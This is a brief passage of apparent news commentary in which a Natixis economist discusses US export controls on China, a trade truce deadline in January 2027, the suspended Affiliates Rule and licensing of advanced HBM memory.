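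Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blame divisions within the US administration for the latest restrictions. She thinks Beijing needs to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" by negotiating with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the G20 summit in Miami in December. The deadline for extending the truce is January 10, 2027, when the suspension of the Affiliates Rule also ends. American negotiators could offer to extend that suspension again, which would concede less than relief on HBM because Chinese designers would still need a license for advanced memory.
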